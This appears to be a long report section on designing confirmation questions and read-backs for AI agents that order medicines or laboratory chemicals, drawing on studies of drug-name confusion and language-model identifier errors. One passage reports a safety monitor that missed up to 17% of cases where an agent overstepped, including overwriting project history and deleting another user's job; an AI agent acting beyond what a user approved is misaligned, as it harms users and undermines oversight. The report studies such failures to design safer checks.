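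A position paper recommends that developers require an explicit check before a consequential action and offer users alternatives instead of one recommendation. It also proposes grouping related actions for a single review and letting software check whatever needs no judgement. Employers would add breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. The paper gathers evidence for the separate measures but doesn't test them together. It also acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

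The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and would reserve it for decisions that need it, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Anthropic's argument is strong for questions about a substance that a database can settle, such as whether a dose is within range, but weak on which drug the doctor meant, because only the doctor can confirm that.

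### A model that schedules confirmations

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of questions as a scheduling problem. Their model covers an agent that works through a task in several steps, where an error in one step spoils the steps after it. For each step, a designer supplies four inputs:

- the probability that the agent gets the step right
- the time the user needs to confirm the result at that point
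- the time the user needs to inspect the step when searching for an error
- the time the agent needs to redo it

The model compares possible places for the next confirmation. For each place, it adds the time to confirm, the expected time to find and repair any error since the last confirmation, and the expected time to finish the task. The chance that nothing has gone wrong is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right. In the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues used, the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight steps without an error in about a third of runs (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34). The model works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

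Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early, but the extra confirmations made the task 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. Identifying the substance is an early step, and all the later ones depend on it, so this result supports asking straight after the database lookup, before the agent calculates amounts or writes instructions.

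However, the model minimises time, not harm. Suppose the agent picks the wrong record once in 1,000 orders, a read-back takes five seconds, and cancelling and replacing a wrong order takes ten minutes. Reading back all 1,000 orders would take 5,000 seconds, while fixing the one error would take 600. The model would therefore favour skipping the read-back and correcting the wrong order afterwards, which is unacceptable if the patient may take the drug first. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model counts only time. They suggest adding money and risk, and leave compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

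The model also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will notice the error. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also always places a confirmation after the last step, which for a medicine may come after the pharmacy has received the order.

A designer can use the same reasoning but weigh the outcomes differently. A question is worth asking when the chance that the record is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the user will notice the error and by the harm of a substitution, exceeds the burden of asking. That burden must include the attention the question takes away from later ones.

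### What software should check first

The agent should not ask the user a question it can answer from a database. Before showing the user anything, software can check that the record is current and matches every detail the user gave, including strength and form. It can also compare the dose with the usual range, check the drug against the patient's allergies, and recalculate amounts for a laboratory protocol. If the user asked for a tablet and the agent retrieved a patch, the agent should search again. The agent should ask the user to choose when several records fit the request equally well, and to clarify what they meant when other information conflicts with the request.

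Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how a developer can sort actions before review. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse. A language model reviews the rest in two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage rechecks the flagged actions.

On 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. But the slower stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. An agent that handles drugs or chemicals faces the same trade-off, because a rule that spares the user needless questions will also suppress some necessary ones.

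In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. With medicines, "renew her blood pressure prescription" might be mistaken for consent to change from tablets to a patch. The software should therefore check whether the user approved this particular record, not just a similar one.

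The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive search results either, mainly because they might contain an attacker's hidden instructions, so it can't determine whether the agent found or made up an identifier that the user never mentioned. A checker for substances needs that information, so it should fetch the record and the list of candidates directly from the database.

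Rule-based software can find only the problems its rules describe. At the Shanghai hospital, the system flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray, until pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April 2024. In May it flagged 3,022. The same system issued a prescription if the reviewing pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, but an agent that has decided it needs to ask should not treat silence as confirmation.

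### Signs that an order needs a question

The agent should ask when more than one record fits everything the user said, as with "clonidine 0.1 mg". In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to somebody else. When comparing records, the software should consider only differences that matter, such as ingredient, strength or form, because asking about two makers of the same tablet would waste the user's attention.

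The right record can also be missing from the list, as Rozo was at Cali. If no candidate matches the user's words or a recognised synonym, the agent should say so and ask for more detail. It should not offer the nearest name for approval, because that would encourage the user to accept it.

The agent should doubt even a single exact match if another drug or strength closely resembles it. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* (2018) examines pharmacy software that already gives alerts for such cases. It cites Dutch pharmacy incidents in which staff chose the wrong drug. A third involved similar names, and nearly half involved confusion between strengths, such as pramipexole 0.375 mg and 3.75 mg. A list of confusable pairs should therefore include strengths as well as names.

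On its own, though, this trigger would make the agent ask about every clonidine order, and a heart specialist who prescribes the drug every day would soon stop reading the questions. It works better combined with another sign, such as a drug that is new for this patient or a name the agent took from speech.

A conflict with the diagnosis is stronger evidence of a mix-up. If a patient has high blood pressure and no history of seizures or panic disorder, an order for clonazepam needs an explanation. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* reports that hospital alerts of this kind can catch confused names, but they depend on good records. In Shanghai, flags for a drug that did not suit the recorded diagnosis held back only 1.7% of prescriptions, compared with 68% for a wrong dose or frequency. Doctors may have had good reasons that were not in the diagnosis field, and an agent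 that asks about every gap in the notes will train them to say yes out of habit.

In a laboratory, the agent can compare the chemical with the written protocol. If the protocol lists lithium tetrafluoroborate and the agent has retrieved lithium hexafluorophosphate, it should stop. This comparison can't catch a mix-up when both salts belong to the same set of experiments, as in the AutoLabs test, because either one would look right. The agent would then have to check which vial each salt is meant for.

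An agent should ask sooner about actions that can't be undone than about those that can. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can review them together and discard any of them, but it asks before the agent reads a sensitive file because reading can't be undone. Draft prescriptions and robot instructions can be held for review in the same way, but the user has to check them before the patient swallows the tablet or the robot mixes the vial.

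It makes more sense for the agent to tolerate less doubt when a mistake could do more harm than to ask whenever an order is irreversible. Even a small doubt should prompt it to ask about a sedative or a reagent that reacts violently with water. For a mild skin cream, it can act on the more likely record and let the user correct the draft later. If irreversibility were the only trigger, the agent would ask every time, because nearly every order becomes irreversible at some point.

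### An illustrative calculation

A clinic's agent might handle 1,000 orders, one of which has the wrong drug in place of the intended one. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* puts wrong-drug errors at one or more per 1,000 prescriptions. That figure is for human errors, and an agent's rate could be higher or lower.

Suppose that 1,000 orders contain one substitution on average. Assume that users tire and catch only 5% of substitutions if the agent asks about every order. They then stop an average of 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 errors. Suppose instead that software ranks the orders by the signs above and the agent asks only about the riskiest 20. Assume that these contain 80% of the substitutions and that users catch 17% of those because they see fewer questions. They then stop an average of 1 × 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136 errors, nearly three times as many, with 2% of the questions.

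| Policy for 1,000 orders | Questions | Share of substitutions covered | Catch rate | Substitutions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every order, users tire | 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Ask about the riskiest 20 | 20 | 80% | 17% | 0.136 |
| Ask about 20, weaker ranking | 20 | 50% | 17% | 0.085 |
| Ask about 20 at random | 20 | 2% | 17% | 0.0034 |
| Ask about every order, users don't tire | 1,000 | 100% | 17% | 0.17 |

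Both catch rates come from Anthropic's testers and dangerous commands, not from doctors and drugs. The 80% is invented. The calculation also assumes that the 20 questions are far enough apart for attention to recover, that a user who notices a substitution corrects it, and that nobody catches an error in the other 980 orders. With these catch rates, selective asking catches more substitutions than asking every time as long as the 20 orders contain more than 29% of them (0.05 divided by 0.17). If users did not tire, asking every time would be better, so the case for selective asking depends on fatigue and on a ranking that somebody has tested.

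The same figures can be used to estimate how harmful a substitution must be to justify a question. Each of the 20 riskiest orders has a 4% chance of being wrong, so the chance that a question stops an error is 0.04 × 0.17, or about 1 in 150. If answering takes five seconds, asking is justified when a substitution would be worse than losing about 12 minutes of the user's time. For an ordinary order with a tired user, the chance is 1 in 20,000 and the threshold is about 28 hours. A serious drug error could easily be worse than that, so asking every time can look reasonable for any single order. The harm is cumulative, because answering a thousand such questions tires the user.

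Over 100,000 orders with 100 substitutions, selective asking would stop about 14 substitutions and let 86 through. Better ranking could stop only about three more, because users would catch just 17 even if the 20 orders in each thousand that the agent asks about included every substitution. With the ranking unchanged, raising users' catch rate on those orders from 17% to 60% would stop 48, so most of the possible improvement would come from changing what the read-back shows and how the user has to answer it.

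## Building the read-back from the record the agent will act on

If the agent repeats the user's word or writes a description from memory, even a careful user can't tell that it has chosen the wrong record, because nothing on the screen comes from that record. For example, a doctor who asked for clonidine would see "clonidine, lowers blood pressure" and approve it, even if the identifier in the order belonged to clonazepam.

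### What language models get wrong about drug names

In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a name and an identifier fail to match. They gave a language model 48 medicine terms and asked for the matching entries in OMOP, a vocabulary that hospitals use to standardize research data. Without access to the vocabulary, the model got none of them right. Five of its identifiers did not exist, and the other 43 were real but did not match the names the model had written beside them. A database would reject the five invented identifiers but accept the other 43, and a read-back made from the model's text would have looked fine in all 43 cases.

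When the model could search the vocabulary, it returned a valid identifier for all 48 terms and took about three seconds longer per term. A valid identifier can still be the wrong one. In a broader test that also covered measurements and procedures, reviewers judged 12 of 142 choices (8.5%) completely wrong. Human experts had done worse on the same terms, with 35 wrong, so the search is well worth having, but a read-back is still needed.

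Newer models also invent identifiers. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist, and about 4% of the distinct codes had been retired. When they chose from five retrieved candidates, they invented almost no codes, but only 16% to 20% of their answers matched the reference answers. That match rate may understate the models' accuracy, because software from the researchers' company helped produce the reference answers. The scoring also excluded medicines, so the rates for drug names could differ.

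Software can reject many invented codes without consulting a database, because some identifiers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. For a CAS number, the software multiplies the other digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, then adds the results and compares the last digit of the sum with the check digit. Naphthalene's number, 91-20-3, gives 0×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 9×4 = 43, which ends in 3 and so matches. Born and colleagues found that a wrong check digit accounted for nearly all the malformed codes in most of their tests, but the check can't detect a real number that belongs to the wrong chemical.

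Some developers of medical datasets have stopped accepting identifiers from a model. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) treats its model's diagnosis codes as candidates to check and discards the model's SNOMED codes. *MTDiag* (2026) reports that MedGemma, Google's medical model, confidently invented identifiers. In direct database searches, exact matching missed too many terms, and looser matching favoured names that merely looked similar.

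A model that describes a drug from memory can get it wrong by inferring the description from the name. Many drug names have standard endings that indicate a class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented stems, producing names such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models about them. The models often chose the definition that fitted the ending, and they accepted these names as real drugs more readily than names with an invented ending. Some took "tablecillin" for a medicine. In the three models checked for signs of doubt, 66% to 98% of the answers that accepted a non-existent drug expressed no doubt.

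They also estimated how much models rely on the endings of real drug names. For each of 653 drugs, they compared the real name with versions that had an invented ending, an invented version of the rest of the name, or both. If a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real, and 0.1 when both parts are invented, the ending alone supplies (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of what the model seems to know about the drug. On multiple-choice questions, the ending was the main source of this apparent knowledge for 120 of the drugs in one model and for just over 200 in each of two others. These were small open models, and a large current model probably knows more drugs individually. However, on multiple-choice questions, the larger models in the study followed the endings of invented names more often.

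One mistake in the study shows how this could make a read-back misleading. Antazoline is an antihistamine for eye allergies, and naphazoline is a decongestant that narrows blood vessels. One model's output described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels. If a user wanted naphazoline and the agent had retrieved antazoline, this description would hide the difference that should have alerted the user. Asking the model to explain its answer would not help much. Mo and colleagues asked three models to justify their choices for 70 real drugs where the ending of the name had guided the answer, and no model's explanations mentioned the ending more than three times.

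Part of a longer name can mislead a model in the same way. *Improving Drug Identification in Overdose Death Surveillance using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case where a model labelled MDMA as methamphetamine, a different drug whose name appears inside MDMA's full chemical name.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, found similar guessing about the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. One model listed only saiga horn for a capsule named after it, although the capsule has ten ingredients. The same model listed licorice for 153 of the medicines, but only 55 contain it.

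Li and colleagues then tested whether models could identify correct ingredient lists. They left 110 lists intact and replaced half of the ingredients in each of another 110. One model classified every list as correct and so scored 50%. Its score rose to 82% when software added ten relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia to each question. The published scores imply that it still accepted 39 of the 110 altered lists. The model was small and is now old, but a designer still has little reason to let a model summarize a record when ordinary software can copy the fields exactly.

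### From the record to the approval

The language model's part in the read-back should end when it has chosen an identifier. Ordinary software then uses it to fetch the record and fills a fixed template with the name, strength, form and whatever else the user needs to see. Ahn and colleagues' system asks the model to return the name and class along with the identifier. That may be convenient for research data, but in a read-back it is unnecessary and gives the model a chance to miscopy them.

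The software should take each value from a structured field where one exists, because label text often covers several products. Bryant Ranch Prepack's *HydrALAZINE Hydrochloride Tablets USP* (2023) is the data file behind a US label for hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine. Its strength field correctly lists 50 mg, but its descriptive text lists 10, 25, 50 and 100 mg because the manufacturer uses the same paragraph for every strength. Software that took the strength from that paragraph could display any of the four.

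Next, the display puts the user's own words beside the record's name. These must be the words as typed or transcribed, not the agent's interpretation. "MS", for example, can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. If the agent expands it to "morphine sulfate" and shows that as the request, the request will match the record, and a user who wanted magnesium sulfate may think the order is correct. Showing the original "MS" makes it clear that the agent had to guess. With a spoken order, the transcript also lets the user see whether the agent misheard.

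The software then marks the differences, as the retired controllers who advised MITRE wanted for aviation read-backs. If a doctor asks for "metoprolol 50", a heart and blood pressure medicine, the comparison might look like this:

| Detail | User's words | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | metoprolol | metoprolol tartrate | Salt added |
| Strength | 50 | 50 mg | Unit added |
| Form | none given | ordinary tablet | Form added |

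The agent added every detail marked here, and none of them contradicts the request. This will usually be the case, because software should already have sent the agent back to search if the record conflicted with the user's words. Additions are worth marking because the user has never considered them. The unit is harmless in this case, so a designer could leave it unmarked to make the salt and form stand out.

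Comparing strengths takes some pharmaceutical knowledge. *TOPROL-XL (metoprolol succinate) extended-release tablets* (2007) explains that the 25 mg tablets contain 23.75 mg of metoprolol succinate, because the manufacturer states the strength as the equivalent amount of metoprolol tartrate. The succinate salt is slightly lighter, so less of it is needed to supply the same amount of drug. A program that compared the user's "25 mg" with the weight of the ingredient would report a difference that doesn't matter, so it should compare the request with the strength on the label instead.

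When the user approves, the software stores the identifier, the values it displayed, and the version of the database. Just before the agent acts, the software checks that the outgoing order has the same identifier and values. Without this check, the agent could show one record, get approval for it, then search again and place the order from a different one.

The approval also has to be as specific as the order. Bryant Ranch Prepack's file has separate codes for hydralazine, its hydrochloride salt, the 50 mg tablet and the original manufacturer's product. Below the tablet's code are five more codes, differing only in the last digit, for bottles of 10, 30, 60, 90 and 120 tablets. The read-back should use the same code as the order and show the detail that code adds, such as "bottle of 120".

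A later change to the product, salt, strength or supplier's item cancels the approval, and the agent has to ask again. For example, a pharmacy may run out of a tablet, or a chemical supplier may offer a solution as a replacement for a powder. To avoid needless questions about a new manufacturer, the original read-back can state that approval covers equivalent tablets from other makers. The software can then accept a replacement with the same ingredient, salt, strength and form, and ask only if one of these differs. With laboratory chemicals, it should also compare purity, concentration and water content.

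### Finding what separates the likeliest mix-ups

It is better to work out which substances the agent might have confused with the one in the record and show the details that differ. If a template showed every field, the user would have to find the important one. Software can start with the candidates the agent rejected in its search, then add drugs on lists of confusable names, other salts and forms of the same ingredient, and, for chemicals, compounds with the same formula.

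Hydroxyzine hydrochloride 25 mg tablets, an antihistamine for anxiety and itching, could be confused with hydralazine 25 mg or with hydroxyzine pamoate capsules. The drug's class or purpose would distinguish it from hydralazine. Hydroxyzine pamoate is another salt of the same drug, so the salt and form are needed to tell those two apart. The read-back therefore needs at least two distinguishing fields, such as "antihistamine" and "hydrochloride tablet". If there isn't room to cover every likely mix-up, the designer should prioritize those that are most probable and would do the most harm.

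The next table compares five easily confused pairs. The strengths and formulas for the first pair come from FDA's *Hydroxyzine Hydrochloride Tablets USP* (2014), Bryant Ranch Prepack's file, and the *Hydroxyzine* and *Hydralazine* entries in PubChemLite, a selection of PubChem data hosted by the University of Luxembourg. These formulas leave out the hydrochloride.

| Pair | Name | Strength or purity | Class | Formula | Drawing |
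|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyzine and hydralazine | Similar beginning and ending | Both 10, 25 and 50 mg; hydralazine also 100 mg | Antihistamine; blood pressure medicine | C₂₁H₂₇ClN₂O₂; C₈H₈N₄ | Three separate rings and a chain; two joined rings |
| Prednisone and prednisolone | Two extra letters | Both include 5 mg tablets | Both corticosteroids | C₂₁H₂₆O₅; C₂₁H₂₈O₅ | Differ at one carbon atom |
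| Metoprolol tartrate and succinate | Same first word | Both include 25, 50 and 100 mg | Both beta blockers | (C₁₅H₂₅NO₃)₂·C₄H₆O₆; (C₁₅H₂₅NO₃)₂·C₄H₆O₄ | Same drug molecule, different acid |
| Sodium nitrite and sodium nitrate | One letter | Similar purities | Both inorganic salts | NaNO₂; NaNO₃ | One more oxygen atom in nitrate |
| 1-propanol and 2-propanol | One digit | Similar purities | Both alcohols | Both C₃H₈O | Oxygen on an end carbon; on the middle carbon |

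Strength does not distinguish the members of any of the five pairs, except for the 100 mg hydralazine tablet. Class separates only hydroxyzine from hydralazine, although a chemist could use the narrower classes "primary alcohol" and "secondary alcohol" to separate the propanols. The formula distinguishes four pairs but not the propanols, which contain the same atoms. It also fails for metoprolol if the software leaves the salt out of the formula.

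No single field, as users and databases commonly give it, distinguishes all five pairs. The full name and the complete drawing differ in every pair, but users often say just "metoprolol" or "propanol", and a database may draw only the main molecule and omit the acid that forms the salt. Even complete names may differ by only one character, and complete drawings by only one atom, which people may not notice.

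The best field for metoprolol is the release type, which isn't in the table. The succinate tablets release the drug slowly, so "extended-release" separates them from ordinary tartrate tablets. The dosing schedule is less reliable. Patients take the succinate once a day, but the FDA label for Lopressor, a brand of metoprolol tartrate, also allows a single daily dose for high blood pressure. A designer needs to check the actual values in both records before relying on a field, because a difference that is true in general may not hold for the order in question.

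For the two sodium salts, a hazard warning may be more useful than a class, since nitrite is considerably more poisonous than nitrate. For the propanols, a common name can help, because many people know 2-propanol as isopropyl alcohol. Prednisone and prednisolone are harder for a general reader to tell apart. They treat largely the same conditions, and the liver converts prednisone into prednisolone. For most patients, the same dose in milligrams has much the same effect, so confusing them usually does less harm than confusing hydroxyzine with hydralazine. The confusion matters more in severe liver disease, when the conversion may not work well. A read-back can highlight the extra "ol" in prednisolone and, for a patient with severe liver disease, add that the liver has to convert prednisone.

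### When the record itself is wrong

A read-back copied from the record repeats any mistakes in it. A common mistake is to treat a salt and its parent compound as the same substance. The hydralazine record in Probes & Drugs, a database of research compounds, lists the hydrochloride as a synonym, along with a resin-bound version and one with heavier hydrogen atoms. It gives three CAS numbers. A separate record in the database, *Hydralazine Hydrochloride*, lists plain hydralazine as a synonym and gives two of the same CAS numbers. A search for "hydralazine" or either shared number could therefore lead to both records.

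In a laboratory, treating a drug and its salt as the same substance changes how much drug goes into a vial. One millimole of hydralazine weighs 160 mg, while one millimole of the hydrochloride weighs 197 mg. If an agent uses the hydralazine weight and the robot dispenses the hydrochloride, the vial will contain about 19% too little hydralazine. The mistake would matter less in an order for tablets, because hydralazine tablets contain the hydrochloride. But merging metoprolol's salts would hide the difference between a slow-release tablet and an ordinary one.

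Water causes the same problem. Copper sulfate, for example, comes as a dry powder and as blue crystals that contain water. A millimole weighs 160 mg as the powder but 250 mg as the crystals. If a database merges the two under one name, the read-back can show "copper sulfate" and the correct formula for the dry powder while the bottle on the shelf contains the crystals.

A drug's name can point to the wrong salt even when a database has a separate record for each one. The tablets in FDA's hydroxyzine label have "hydrochloride" in their name, but the label's chemical description gives two units of hydrogen chloride for each molecule of drug. NCATS, a centre within the US National Institutes of Health, has separate database records for the form with one hydrogen chloride (NCATS) and the form with two (NCATS). An agent that interpreted "hydrochloride" literally could choose the first, although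 the label describes the second, which is about 9% heavier.

Product data can also contain the name of a drug that is not in the product. Guideline Central's *Metoprolol succinate (TOPROL XL) Drug Information* reproduces label data containing the words "metoprolol tartrate", presumably because the manufacturer expresses the strength of the succinate in terms of the tartrate. A text search for the tartrate could therefore return the succinate. The software should search only the active-ingredient field.

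ChEBI, a chemical database run by the European Bioinformatics Institute, gives the salt hydroxyzine pamoate its own entry and links it to hydroxyzine with the relation "has part". An agent can follow that link from the salt to the drug without treating the two as identical.

Where the database is less carefully curated, software can use synonyms to find candidates but should not treat them as proof that two substances are the same. Otherwise a bad synonym could also suppress the mark that alerts the user to an added salt. A record with more than one CAS number needs checking before the agent uses it. The software can calculate the formula, weight and InChIKey from the structure and compare them with the values in the record. The two NCATS records for hydroxyzine have different InChIKeys, so this comparison would distinguish them even if both had the same name.

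Checking a second database helps only if its entries did not come from the first. ContaminantDB lists hydroxyzine pamoate and hydroxyzine hydrochloride as synonyms of hydroxyzine, and cites HMDB, a database of substances found in the human body, as the source for both. An agent that checked both databases would find that they agree, but probably only because a mistake in HMDB was copied into ContaminantDB.

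For a laboratory chemical, the bottle's label is a better check because it usually gives the formula weight. A read-back that includes this number lets the chemist compare the record with the material that will go into the vial. If the screen shows 159.6 for copper sulfate and the bottle shows 249.7, the agent has used the record for the anhydrous form and needs to recalculate.

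## Showing a medicine's name, strength, class or purpose

When software copies the read-back from the record, the designer still has to choose which fields to show. For a medicine, the main candidates are its name, strength, class and purpose. A user can catch a substitution only if a displayed field differs between the two medicines and the user knows which value to expect. Researchers have counted how many confusable pairs some of these fields distinguish, but have rarely tested whether people notice the difference.

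### Spelling the name or giving two names

*Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* (National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, 2001) offers three ways to confirm a drug's name in a spoken order: spelling it, giving both the brand and generic names, or saying what the drug is for. Whoever takes the order should then repeat all of it in the same way. The council doesn't say which of the three works best.

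Spelling a drug's name aloud helps guard against mishearing. In one case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a nurse passed on an order for "Viscerol", and the pharmacy worked out that the doctor wanted Vistaril, a brand of hydroxyzine. Letters can sound alike too, so the advisory suggests saying "D as in David". Spelling aloud matters for an agent that works by voice. On a screen, the user can already see the spelling but may not notice that a few letters are wrong.

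Giving both the brand and generic names works because the two seldom resemble each other, so drugs that look alike under one name often look different under the other. *Exploring the Potential for Using Drug Indications* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues, 2017) examined 33 pairs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reported as confusing. The generic name separated only eight pairs (24%), but in 22 of the 33 the generic names were the ones that looked alike. All eight were among the ten pairs of brand names, and they included Flomax (tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate) and Volmax (albuterol, for asthma). The generic name did not separate Taxol and Taxotere, two cancer drugs whose generic names, paclitaxel and docetaxel, are also similar. The study counts Zantac and Zyrtec as the other brand-name pair that it failed to separate, although most readers could probably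 tell their generic names, ranitidine and cetirizine, apart.

That study did not test the reverse, adding a brand name to a generic name. This should help a user who knows the brand, but many older drugs have brands that younger doctors have never prescribed. The benefit may also be small. A doctor who wanted clonidine and sees "clonazepam (Klonopin)" has two chances to notice the error, but both names start with much the same sound as "clonidine".

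Patients need both the brand and generic names because the box at home may carry only one. Someone who knows their tablets as Lopressor could reject a correct read-back of "metoprolol", or accept a wrong one because they assume all generic names look strange.

### Tall man lettering

Tall man lettering capitalizes the letters that differ between two drug names, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. The FDA, the Joint Commission and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) endorse it, and many hospitals use it on screens and labels.

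*A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) covers 11 studies of the method, nearly all done in laboratories. The table gives some of the reported error rates.

| Task | Participants | Ordinary lettering | Tall man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a drug among mock packs | 20 lay people | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Tell similar names apart | 40 engineering students | 24.2% | 8.0% |
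| Tell similar names apart | 40 pharmacy students | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| Compare two different names | 56 younger and older adults | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| Compare two identical names | The same 56 adults | 19.6% | 22.3% |
| Search for a name that is absent | 127 health workers and others | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Of these experiments, the one most like a read-back is in *Tallman lettering as a strategy for differentiation in look-alike, sound-alike drug names* (DeHenau, Becker and Bello, 2016). Health professionals and consumers tried to spot when one drug name changed into another. According to the review, the 80 participants noticed 95.1% of changes with tall man letters and 85.9% without, so the capitals cut misses by about two-thirds. But the participants were looking for changes and expected to find them, unlike a doctor approving the fortieth order of the day.

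One study, however, found more errors with tall man letters, which the reviewers attribute partly to error rates so low that there was little room for improvement. Another found no difference in how many names people picked correctly, with or without time pressure. The small increase in errors for identical names is also a concern because nearly all read-backs are correct, and users may reject them if capitals make people see differences that aren't there.

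Other kinds of emphasis did as well or better. Among the engineering students, errors fell to 5.1% with bold letters, 4.8% with colour, and 3.3% with bold capitals. In a separate experiment, people responded faster to tall man letters than to ordinary lettering only if they knew why some letters were capitals. An agent that uses tall man letters should therefore explain them once.

The hospital evidence is much less encouraging. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy* describes a study of pharmacy records from more than 1.6 million stays at 42 US children's hospitals between 2004 and 2012. The researchers looked for cases in which staff ordered one drug and soon switched to another with a similar name. They chose 12 such mix-ups in advance, according to *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*. These switches occurred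 about 0.9 times per 1,000 stays, and the rate did not fall after 2007, when a Joint Commission recommendation led many hospitals to adopt the lettering.

That result doesn't prove that capitals are useless. Larmené-Beld and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether each hospital had introduced them, when, or for which drugs. The measure is also hard to interpret, because a switch is a possible error that somebody caught. Capitals could reduce switches by keeping doctors from choosing the wrong drug but increase them by helping staff notice wrong orders afterwards, and the two effects could cancel out.

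Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter (2015), in *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, also find fault with the method, but they agree that there is no evidence that the lettering prevents errors in clinical practice. ISMP's *Look Alike Tallman Letters* answers such doubts by arguing that waiting for irrefutable proof undervalues the existing evidence, and it recommends the lettering as one measure among several. That is reasonable for a measure that takes so little effort. A designer can use capitals or bold type in a read-back but shouldn't count on them to catch any particular share of errors.

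Laboratory and hospital studies also measure different mistakes. Capitals help someone who knows the right name but might misread the one on the screen, and do much less for a doctor who has the wrong name in mind. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* quotes Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, who suggests that electronic prescribing may have replaced old name errors with new ones. She says a prescriber writing on paper was more likely to have had the right drug in mind. A prescriber using a screen can know the right drug and still click the entry beside it.

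### How pharmacists and nurses did with similar names

*Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses* (Tsuji, Irisa and colleagues, 2015) gives a rare count of real mistakes that got past two human checks. At Kyushu University Hospital in Japan, one pharmacist prepares a medicine, another inspects it, and a nurse checks it before the patient takes it. Over eight years and 758,310 inpatient prescriptions, the hospital recorded 3,630 errors in preparing tablets and other oral medicines.

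| Error | Missed by inspecting pharmacists | Missed by nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 11.2% (73 of 650) | 12.3% (9 of 73) |
| Wrong strength | 9.7% (38 of 392) | 15.8% (6 of 38) |
| Wrong number of tablets | 4.5% (117 of 2,588) | 1.7% (2 of 117) |

Tsuji and colleagues then pooled the drug and strength errors and divided them by how similar the two names were. When the names had little in common, nurses missed 8.8% of the errors and pharmacists missed 11.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the names were similar, nurses missed 20.9% (9 of 43) and pharmacists missed 9.2% (43 of 466). Because the nurses had only 43 of these cases, their true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

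The researchers think that nurses know less than pharmacists about which drugs people confuse, but there are other possible reasons. Nurses saw only the errors that a pharmacist had already missed, which were probably the harder ones. Pharmacists, unlike nurses on the wards, could also compare the short identification code on a Japanese tablet with the correct code, which the hospital prints on the prescription. For example, Plavix and Prazaxa, two drugs that prevent blood clots, begin with the same two characters in Japanese and both come in a 75 mg size, but their codes are "sa 75" and "R 75".

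These catch rates, around 80% to 90%, are far better than the rates for people approving agents' commands. But the staff were holding the medicine and comparing it with a written order, while a user reading an agent's screen often has only their own memory to check against. The real rates were also somewhat lower than the published ones, because errors that nobody noticed weren't counted. Still, the study gives designers a reason not to rely on the name alone for users who don't work with drug names all day. For a patient renewing a prescription, the code on the tablets at home could help catch an error, as it did for the pharmacists, provided the record includes the code and the pharmacy hasn't changed manufacturers.

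### Strength

Showing the strength can help the user notice a wrong drug when the intended drug doesn't come in that strength. Metoprolol, for the heart, and metoclopramide, for nausea, are easy to confuse by name. Metoprolol tablets usually contain 25 mg or more, while metoclopramide tablets contain 5 or 10 mg, so a doctor who wanted 50 mg of metoprolol has good reason to question "metoclopramide 10 mg".

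The Pennsylvania nurse who heard "Klonopin 0.1 mg" had a similar clue, since ordinary Klonopin tablets start at 0.5 mg. An agent that made the same mistake would find no 0.1 mg Klonopin tablet in the database, a sign that it has the wrong drug.

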